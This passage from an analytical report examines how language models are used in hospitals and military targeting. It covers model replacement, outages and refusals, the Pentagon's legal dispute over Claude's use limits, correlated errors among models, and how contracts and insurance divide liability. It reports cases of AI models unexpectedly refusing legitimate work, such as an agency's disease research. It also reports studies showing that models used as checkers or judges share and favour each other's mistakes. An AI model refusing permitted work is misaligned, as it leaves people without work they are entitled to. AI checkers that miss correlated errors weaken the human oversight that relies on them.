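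A copy of the model on the customer's own machines isn't retired in this way. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats as undisputed that Claude models on Pentagon systems are static and that a new version is a separate model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before use.

### Outages and refusals

Outages are easy to notice but can still be frequent. If the model, the cloud host, the vendor's software and the hospital's network each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four work at once 99.6% of the time, which leaves about 35 hours a year without the tool. A doctor can write notes by hand for an afternoon, but a targeting cell that has shrunk to 20 people because software does the rest can't return to manual work as easily.

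In the best-known recent case of a supplier's fault stopping care, a faulty security-software update from CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations and appointments. Some language-model products reduce the risk of losing service by switching to a second model when the first stops responding. Unless the screen shows the switch, the doctor unknowingly reads drafts from a model that the hospital may never have tested.

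Refusals can come from the model's training or from a filter around it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Such refusals are hard to test for because they depend on the subject. Models rarely refused ARMOR's questions about military law, but they could refuse a disease researcher's questions much more often.

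### Why a new model doesn't simply slot in

The vendor tuned its instructions, thresholds and checks to the old model, often by trial and error. Suppose a tool returns a case to staff when the model's stated confidence is below 80%, and with the old model it returned 300 cases in 1,000. If the new model's stated confidence is generally higher, the tool might return only 100. Staff might see the smaller workload as an improvement, but the tool would now be answering 200 more cases itself, some of them wrongly.

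Staff will also have adapted to the old model's errors. Doctors who know that it tends to drop the eleventh medicine from a letter will look for it, but this knowledge doesn't help if the new model lists every medicine and confuses doses instead. For example, if the old model got 5% of letters wrong and doctors caught 60% of those, 2% of letters went out wrong. If the new model gets only 4% wrong but doctors catch 40% of those because the errors are less familiar, 2.4% go out wrong. More patients' letters would then contain errors even though the new model is more accurate, at least until doctors learn which errors it tends to make.

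A careful replacement therefore takes several steps:

1. List every function that uses the model, including those inside tools bought from other companies.
2. Run the test cases through the old model and save its answers while it is still available. After retirement nobody can do this.
3. Adjust the instructions, thresholds and checks to the new model on one set of cases, then test the result on cases that played no part in the adjustment.
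4. Run both models on real work, with staff seeing only the old one's output.
5. Switch one ward or unit at a time, tell its staff what has changed, and keep the old version ready in case the new one disappoints.
6. Measure again how many errors reviewers catch.

Running the old and new models on the same letters reduces the checking needed to find out which is better. If the models agree on 920 of 1,000 letters, clinicians need to examine only the other 80, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes each. If the new model is right on 50 of those and the old one on 30, the new one makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 letters. But this comparison can't reveal errors that both models share, and if the outputs are free text, someone must first decide which ones differ in substance.

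An organisation that frequently replaces its models has to repeat most of this work each time. The Pentagon's 30-day adoption rule therefore creates extra work that is easy to overlook.

### How the Pentagon came to remove Claude

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude couldn't carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

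On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

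Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The campaign against Iran, in which Central Command used Claude, began the next day. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

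Civilian agencies had less time. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services was already preparing to disable the model when it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", although that inventory should come first. One Anthropic partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts.

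Palantir was also exposed. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that its products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). In May the Pentagon expanded from one cleared AI company to eight, which made a substitute easier to find, but each application built around Claude still needs new instructions and tests for whichever model replaces it.

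The removal took longer than the original order implied. The 180 days ended on 1 September, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses, an answer that does not rule out other uses.

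### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, and found the company's harm "relatively contained" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

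The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
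| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation stands for Pentagon work |

Lin found that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but had no legal basis for the broader measures. The government first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It later dropped that claim, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and cited a loss of trust instead. Lin gave this argument little weight, partly because Michael had written to Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

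The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied on a broader definition of risk. The 2018 law covers a supplier that may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review, the majority counted training as manipulation because Anthropic uses it to make Claude decline certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

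The appeals court majority's main practical concern was that a model could fail in the middle of a mission. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. The Pentagon had not followed the procedures the law requires in advance, but the majority treated this failure as harmless.

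The evidence for a mid-mission failure was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) cites as evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. The refusals match the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model. Lin's ruling treats as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. That reasoning fits poorly with a system in which every new version is a new model that the Pentagon tests first.

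The concern still has some basis, because testing can miss rare refusals. If a new version refused one legitimate request in 1,000, a tester who tried 500 requests would have a 61% chance of seeing no refusals.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law requires deception or subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review gives the more ordinary example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

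On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreign actors to every contractor, excuses missing notice, conflicts with earlier decisions on fair procedure, and ignores evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

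Lin's order still blocks the wider bans, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. Contractors have to work out how far that exclusion reaches, for instance whether it covers an accounting tool that uses Claude.

### Do a supplier's limits make the model unreliable?

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side. It says that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access can be an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. Losing a tool halfway through an operation harms a commander whatever the supplier intended. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, that was a bad arrangement for a war, because the military can't plan around a decision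 the company hasn't made yet.

But the dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and they can't make a model stop. Unexpected refusals come from training, and other companies' models have them too. In WARBENCH, the public version of GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as the public version of Claude, so the Pentagon can't assume that a supplier with looser terms has a model that refuses less often, and it has to test whichever model it buys for refusals.

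The case for the limits is strongest on autonomous weapons. Claude's decisions in WARBENCH got much worse when reports contradicted one another, which happens constantly in war, and without a human making the decision, nobody would catch the resulting errors. A developer that knows its model's weaknesses is right to say where the model shouldn't be used. The surveillance limit has less to do with reliability than with a judgment about privacy and the law, and there the majority's view that the president and the defence secretary should strike the balance carries more weight.

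These limits also protect less than they seem to, because the supplier can't check compliance on a closed network. They are useful mostly as a warning. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials argue developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. This matters for accuracy too, because training a model to leave a gap instead of guessing a dose or a building's use also teaches it to decline tasks. A customer that treats every refusal as a defect will tend to get a model that guesses.

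A usage limit written down before purchase does little harm to reliability, since the customer can buy another tool for the excluded task. A limit that is vague, or that either side can reinterpret during an operation, does more harm. An abrupt ban affects more work than either kind of limit, because staff must replace the model even in undisputed tasks, such as summarising documents, before they have finished testing its successor.

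## What happens when many users depend on the same few models?

A language model might tend to read "MS" in a medical note as multiple sclerosis, even where the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If only one clinic uses the model, the mistake stays in that clinic. But if the family doctor's summary tool, the emergency department's note-drafting tool and the specialist's advice tool all use the model, the same mistake can recur at every step of care for a patient with a narrowed valve. The specialist then has three documents from three vendors' tools that all mention multiple sclerosis, and will probably read them as confirmation.

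In farming, a monoculture is a field with a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Researchers also use the word when many people depend on the same software, or on products that share a component. That component can be something other than a model, such as the database entry at Minab. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes how the old classification in that entry passed through the targeting process.

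Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In their model, companies rank job applicants with either a shared algorithm or their own recruiters. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than each company's recruiters, the companies can make worse hires overall when they all use it, because they all misjudge the same applicants.

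*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied how often the same people get a bad result from every system. Sharing training data reliably made this more common. For systems adapted from the same foundation model, the results were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation. Two hospital tools built on GPT-4 might therefore make errors on different patients if their vendors adapted it very differently, but a hospital can't assume that they will.

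### What correlation does to a second check

Let p be the share of cases that each of two systems gets wrong. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems always fail on the same cases. Both are wrong with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. When p is 5%, independent errors coincide in 0.25% of cases. If r is 0.6, they coincide in about 3.1% of cases, or about 12 times as often.

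This matters most when a vendor uses a second model to check the first. Suppose one model drafts 1,000 discharge letters, and 50 contain an error. A second, equally accurate model writes its own version of each letter from the same records, and a clinician reviews every letter on which the two differ. The table assumes, for now, that two wrong versions always match.

| Correlation r | Both models wrong | Errors missed, out of 50 | Letters sent to the clinician |
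|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 12 | 76 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 31 | 38 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0 |

When r is 0.6, the checker misses most of the errors, even though it is as accurate as an independent one. It also sends the clinician fewer letters, so a hospital that chose the checker with the fewest alarms would pick the worse one.

Two models can both be wrong but give different answers. If they give the same answer only 60% of the time when both are wrong, about 19 of the 50 errors go undetected instead of 31. But they are much more likely to match when the error is an omission, because two drafts that leave out the same drug look alike.

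### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this matching on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they cannot serve as r in the formula.

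Buying the second model from another company may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer matched only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

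Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models using a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. Again, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held within each subject category, including the health category in one of the two question sets. This is some evidence that the trend applies to medical knowledge, though exam questions are a poor substitute for patient records.

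Correlated errors also affect models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had answered 51% of a multiple-choice version of the questions correctly and the smaller Qwen model only 41%. WARBENCH, the test of military decisions, may have this problem because its judges were three of the tested models. NOHARM probably has less of it because its judge compared each answer with actions that physicians had already rated.

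The models in both 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer result is no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one of the 15 tested models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model is right.

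Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer, while a discharge letter can go wrong in many more ways. However, two models that use the same hospital record also inherit its mistakes, and the tests don't measure that effect. None of these studies gives a value of r for discharge letters or target files, so the 0.6 in the table is only an illustration.

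### How concentrated the suppliers are

Many clinical vendors don't publish which model they use. When the model is known, it has often come from OpenAI. Nuance's note-drafting tool and many pilots of tools that draft replies to patients used GPT-4, AI Consult in Nairobi used GPT-4o, and Nabla's transcription tool used Whisper. Epic, whose records software many large US hospitals use, announced in 2023 that it would integrate OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. These examples are a few years old, and some of the vendors may have switched. A hospital that buys four AI products could be relying on four different models or on the same one, and it may have to ask each vendor to find out.

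The US military has concentrated its work on one platform, Maven. The military's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A senior Pentagon official said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

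Until 2026 the platform also depended heavily on one model. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites two people who said Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude. The forced removal of Claude has brought in models from several companies, but several checks on the same target may still use one model. If every application developer picks the model with the best test scores, the analyst's summary and the lawyer's brief will come from the same model. Both will also draw on the same databases, whichever models they use.

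Fewer people may notice a shared mistake, too. According to Stan, Palantir's Shyam Sankar says one person can now plan a day of 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. Sankar is promoting his company's product, and other staff still review the plan. But 50 planners would have known different things about the region, and one of them might have doubted an entry that a single planner has no time to open.

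### What users gain by sharing

The theory doesn't show that monoculture is always harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers who used the newest models hired the best applicants. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy made up for the lost variety.

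The simulation's results for applicants are less reassuring. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of its list, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job. Shared errors are worse in medicine and targeting than in hiring. When an employer wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job, but nobody benefits when a model misses a patient's blood infection.

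A strong practical argument for sharing a model is that more people can find its faults. Suppose a model makes the same dangerous error in one letter in 10,000. A hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year would produce about five letters with the error, probably in different wards, and staff might treat them as unrelated mistakes. A hundred such hospitals using the same model would produce about 500, and the developer could fix the fault once for all of them. But somebody has to notice the pattern, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had no way to do that with its chat tools.

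Sharing a model also changes how harm is spread over time. Suppose each model has a 10% chance each year of an update that puts errors into its users' letters. Among 100 hospitals, an average of ten a year would have the fault, whether they all used one model or split evenly among ten. With ten models, some hospitals would be affected in about two years out of three, but practically never all of them. With one model, no hospital would be affected in about nine years out of ten, and all 100 would be affected in the other. Having every hospital affected in the same year is worse if patients depend on other hospitals for a second opinion, or if the regulator and the vendor can't help 100 hospitals at the same time.

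Variety can also mean using a weaker model. In the example of the 50 faulty letters, a replacement checker might be wrong 15% of the time but make errors independently of the first model. Even if it made the same mistake as the first model whenever both were wrong, it would miss only seven or eight of the 50, compared with 31 for the better but correlated checker. However, the clinician would have to look at 185 letters instead of 38. The extra review is probably worthwhile for target files and high-risk medicines, but not for routine appointment letters. In a product with no second check, the weaker model would make three times as many mistakes.

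Separate systems aren't automatically safer either. At Minab, linking the targeting database to the tool that held the analyst's 2019 remark might have saved the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. A public map can be wrong too, but its errors have different causes. A map that correctly labelled half of the schools that a military database listed as something else would catch more of those errors than a second model that reads only the database.

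### Which measurements would settle the balance

Average accuracy can't show whether two products fail together. A hospital or command would have to give both the same cases and record which ones each gets wrong. Goel and colleagues start from an existing formula that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

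Here "agreement" means both models are right or both are wrong. When their error rates are equal, this calculation gives the r in the earlier formula. For example, two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 96.2%, they exceed chance by 0.057 out of a possible 0.095, so r is 0.6. In 1,000 cases, they would then make about 31 joint errors, compared with two or three if their errors were independent. A test doesn't have to be very large to detect that difference.

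The same cases should also go to experienced staff and to any older rule-based software, because a pharmacist may be a better checker than a second model even if the pharmacist's average score is lower. A regulator would need a register of the model and version each product uses to know how many patients a single fault could affect. The benefit of shared repairs can also be measured by recording the time from the first report of a fault until every user has the corrected version.

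The correlation between two models' errors could change what a hospital buys. If the correlation is 0.1 and the error rate is 5%, a second model would catch about 85% of the first one's errors and would be good value. If the correlation is 0.6, it would catch only 38%, and the hospital would probably do better to pay for more of a pharmacist's time.

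## How do contracts and insurance divide the risk?

A patient given the wrong dose of prednisolone has no contract with the companies behind the software. The hospital has a contract with the platform vendor, which has another with the model developer or its cloud host. Each contract covers only claims between its signatories, so a hospital that wants money from the developer usually has to go through the vendor.

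Developers publish standard terms, which large buyers can often improve in private negotiations. A small vendor will probably have to accept them as they are.

### What developers promise about a wrong answer

In its May 2025 agreement for business customers, OpenAI warrants that its services will work largely as their documentation describes. It doesn't promise accurate output, and it makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether an answer is accurate and suitable. A newer version, which also covers ChatGPT for Clinicians, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The newer version probably keeps these provisions, because OpenAI kept them in the terms for US federal buyers that the government approved in April 2026.

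Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer Claude "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate or complete. The customer must decide where human review is appropriate and tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Few doctors have time to check every draft against a recording, so the clause probably protects Anthropic more than it protects patients.

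A false sentence in a discharge letter is therefore not, by itself, a breach of either contract. If a vendor can prove some other breach, its recovery is still capped, usually at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's standard terms do not, and they apply the cap to negligence and product liability claims as far as the law allows. Both companies also exclude indirect losses in most cases, and could argue that compensation paid to a patient counts as an indirect loss.

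The table compares the two with Google and Microsoft. ConductAtlas quotes Google's cap. Microsoft sells its own products and also hosts other companies' models.

| Company | Harm from a wrong answer | Copyright claim over output | Medical or dangerous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At most 12 months' fees, with some exceptions | OpenAI pays, without a cap | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment |
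| Anthropic | At most 12 months' fees | Anthropic pays, without a cap | Customer decides where people must review output |
| Google | At most 12 months' fees or $500, whichever is greater | Google pays, for listed services | High-risk activities prohibited |
| Microsoft | Cap depends on the customer's licensing agreement | Microsoft pays, if the customer meets its conditions | At the customer's own risk |

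The contracts also give customers little protection against changes to the model. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must notify a customer only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Checking whether a new model has halved a 4% error rate takes about 190 hours, so a hospital's vendor would need five people to start testing on the day of the notice to finish in time. The agreement lets the vendor end the contract but gives it no right to keep the old version.

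### Copyright claims and wrong doses

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. All four companies offer one for intellectual property claims. If a hospital tool reproduces a copyrighted memory test in a patient's letter and the test's publisher sues the platform vendor, the developer may have to pay for the defence and any damages. The indemnity doesn't cover an injury, however serious, caused by a wrong dose in the same letter.

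Google Cloud promises to indemnify customers against two kinds of claims, those about the data it used to train its models and those about the models' output. The second promise does not cover errors in the output, though a vendor that reads "we indemnify you for generated output" could easily assume it does. Google Cloud also limits the second promise to a list of services, which includes Gemini but not MedGemma, its open-weight model for medical software.

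Even the copyright cover may be weaker than it looks in a hospital product. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that someone has modified or used in combination with another company's products. Doctors are supposed to correct the model's drafts, and platform vendors combine the model with other software. Anthropic's similar exclusions apply only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Microsoft requires customers to leave its content filters on and, for configurable products, to install the protections it specifies.

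It is reasonable to treat copyright and accuracy differently. The developer chose the training data and can filter output for copied text, so it can estimate the risk of copying better than its customers can. It can't easily estimate the damage from a wrong number without knowing whether the number will be used in a recipe or a prescription.

### When the customer has to protect the developer

Customers also indemnify model providers. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the liability cap doesn't apply. If an injured patient sued OpenAI over a vendor's hospital tool, OpenAI could therefore require the vendor to cover the claim. Anthropic's customers provide a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their data or to breaches of the usage rules. Because that data includes patient records, Anthropic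 and a vendor could disagree about whether the indemnity covers a claim over an incorrect summary of a record.

Microsoft's general terms for online services are the harshest. They define "high-risk use" as any use in which an error or interruption could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must design its product so that such a failure doesn't make people unreasonably unsafe, and must pay all claims arising from high-risk use, without limit, even if Microsoft was negligent. A tool that puts doses in discharge letters seems to fit the definition. Microsoft also states that the services are not medical devices or a substitute for professional judgment.

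Google has tightened its restrictions on some uses. Google Cloud (2019) told US government buyers that its services were not intended for high-risk activities. Its general terms now prohibit such activities, and in October 2026 Google extended the ban to AI agents, along with a ban on handling materials under US arms-export controls, according to ConductAtlas. The Pentagon uses Google's models in Maven, so it has presumably negotiated different terms. A 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which covers a simpler way for developers to access the models, bans use in clinical practice.

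OpenAI's service terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but they also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare. Users of that product must verify its output, must not rely "primarily or solely" on it for decisions about a patient, and must not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. These limits closely match the FDA's criteria for decision support that needs no device review. They probably help OpenAI argue that the product is exempt, and that a doctor who trusted a wrong answer broke the terms.

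The US government has enough bargaining power to refuse some of these terms. In the federal version approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and agreed that its cap would not apply to injury or death caused by its negligence. A veterans' hospital could therefore have a much stronger claim than a private one after the same error. In a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers, the cap still applies to injury or death unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. That version adds a warranty that the services are "intended to operate" in line with the model card, Anthropic's published description of the model, but the word "intended" makes the warranty hard to breach.

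These terms apply to ordinary federal purchases. The Pentagon also negotiates directly with developers, as it did over the "all lawful uses" clause, and the public can rarely see what they agree to.

### What platform vendors pass on

Vendors often pass the developer's conditions on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that binds the vendor's customer to the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. The customer also acknowledges that factual statements in the output may be false and need independent checking. A hospital that signed such a contract would owe duties under a document that Anthropic can change with 30 days' notice.

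IPsoft's *Generative AI* (2024), a business-software vendor's standard terms, requires customers to review output and passes on the model developers' terms. It doesn't cover intellectual-property claims over the output, so IPsoft's customers may lack even the protection that developers commonly offer their direct customers.

Palantir warns investors in its 2025 annual report that its efforts to prevent bugs and defects, and its relationships with vendors, may not turn out as it expects. Every listed company gives such warnings, and they don't determine who pays for a wrong target file. The report also promotes software that "can be ready in days", which leaves little time for the tests a buyer would need before accepting the risk. Bloomberg's sources said after the Minab strike that the government has primary responsibility for Maven's data. If so, that would protect Palantir where the fault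 was an old database entry, but not necessarily where Palantir's own search had missed a newer report.

### A loss of $2 million

Suppose a wrong dose in a discharge letter disables a patient and causes a $2 million loss. The hospital pays the vendor $200,000 a year for the tool, and the vendor pays the developer the same amount for the model. Each contract caps liability at a year's fees. If the patient recovers the full $2 million from the hospital, the hospital can claim at most $200,000 from the vendor, which can then claim at most $200,000 from the developer.

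The developer's payment reimburses the vendor for what it has already paid the hospital, so the hospital still recovers only $200,000 and bears the other $1.8 million, or 90% of the loss. If neither company promised accuracy and neither was negligent, the hospital may bear the whole loss.

The contracts don't bind the patient, who can try to sue the vendor or the developer for the full $2 million. The claim's success would depend on negligence and product liability law, not on the caps. The table shows who ends up paying in five cases, excluding legal costs and insurance.

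| What happens | Hospital | Platform vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovers from the hospital; it has no claim against the vendor | $2.0m | $0 | $0 |
| Patient recovers from the hospital; only the vendor is liable to its customer | $1.8m | $0.2m | $0 |
| Patient recovers from the hospital; both companies are liable to their customers | $1.8m | $0 | $0.2m |
| Patient recovers from the developer; the vendor has promised to cover such claims | $0 | $2.0m | $0 |
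| As above, but the vendor has only $0.5m | $0 | $0.5m | $1.5m |

In the last two cases, the vendor may have sold the hospital a tool for $200,000 a year believing that this was also the most it could lose, while its contract with the developer exposed it to ten times as much. A court might refuse to make the vendor pay for the developer's own negligence, since many US courts expect a contract to state such a promise clearly, but Microsoft's terms do state it.

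OpenAI and Anthropic require most customers to settle disputes by private arbitration. As a result, if a software vendor wins a claim over a faulty model, other vendors that use the same model may never hear about the claim.

### What insurance covers

A doctor's malpractice insurance normally pays for claims that the doctor was negligent in treating a patient. Most policies base coverage on the doctor's conduct, so they would usually cover a claim that a doctor signed a letter with the wrong dose, whether a model or a colleague drafted it. A common limit for an American physician is $1 million per claim, which is half of the loss in the example. Hospitals usually have higher limits or set aside their own money for claims.

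The vendor may have a larger gap in its insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If an insurer adds the broadest one, the policy doesn't cover bodily injury arising from generative AI. The vendor may also have insurance for faults in its technology, but such policies often exclude bodily injury, and many exclude liability that a company has accepted only by contract. A vendor with both policies could therefore have no coverage for a patient's injury. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

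These exclusions are optional, so insurance for generative AI may still be available. A hospital should ask for the vendor's full policy, including the exclusions, because a certificate that shows only a $5 million limit leaves them out. Insurance matters less for targeting, since commercial policies commonly exclude war.

Insurers have good reason to worry when many customers use the same model. If one insurer covers 100 hospitals that share a model, and a faulty update leads to a $2 million claim at each, the insurer has to pay $200 million in a single year. If the hospitals were instead divided among ten independent models, a loss of that size would be very unlikely, even if the average yearly cost were the same.

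### Who should carry the risk

One argument for leaving most of the risk with the hospital or command is that it chooses the task and supervises the staff, while the developer often can't see how customers use its model. Liability would also raise the developer's prices. If each hospital had a $2 million loss once in ten years, full liability would add an average of $200,000 a year to a $200,000 annual fee. Unless the developer could tell careful hospitals from careless ones, both would pay the higher price.

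But only the developer can examine how the model was trained and correct it for everyone, and a low liability cap weakens its reason to do so. Suppose 100 hospitals face that risk, so their expected losses total $20 million a year. A correction that cost $3 million and halved the number of losses would save $10 million a year, but with a cap of $200,000 per loss, the developer would save at most $1 million a year. The developer may still make the correction for fear of losing customers, if customers learn about the fault.

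The argument about supervision is weaker than developers assume in their terms, because reviewers miss many errors and can't correct a model. But the developer shouldn't bear the whole loss either, since many errors begin in the customer's records or the vendor's search. The vendor was best placed to act at five of the seven steps in the discharge-letter example, so capping its liability at one year's fees gives it too little reason to get those steps right.

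A better contract would set a higher liability cap for bodily injury and tie each party's share to what it controlled. The hospital would be liable for its duplicate patient records, the vendor for a search that missed the pharmacist's note, and the developer for an unannounced change to the model or a dangerous fault it knew about and didn't disclose. The vendor would have to keep the exact prompt, the model version and the original draft, because the hospital couldn't otherwise show whose error had caused the injury.

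## Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

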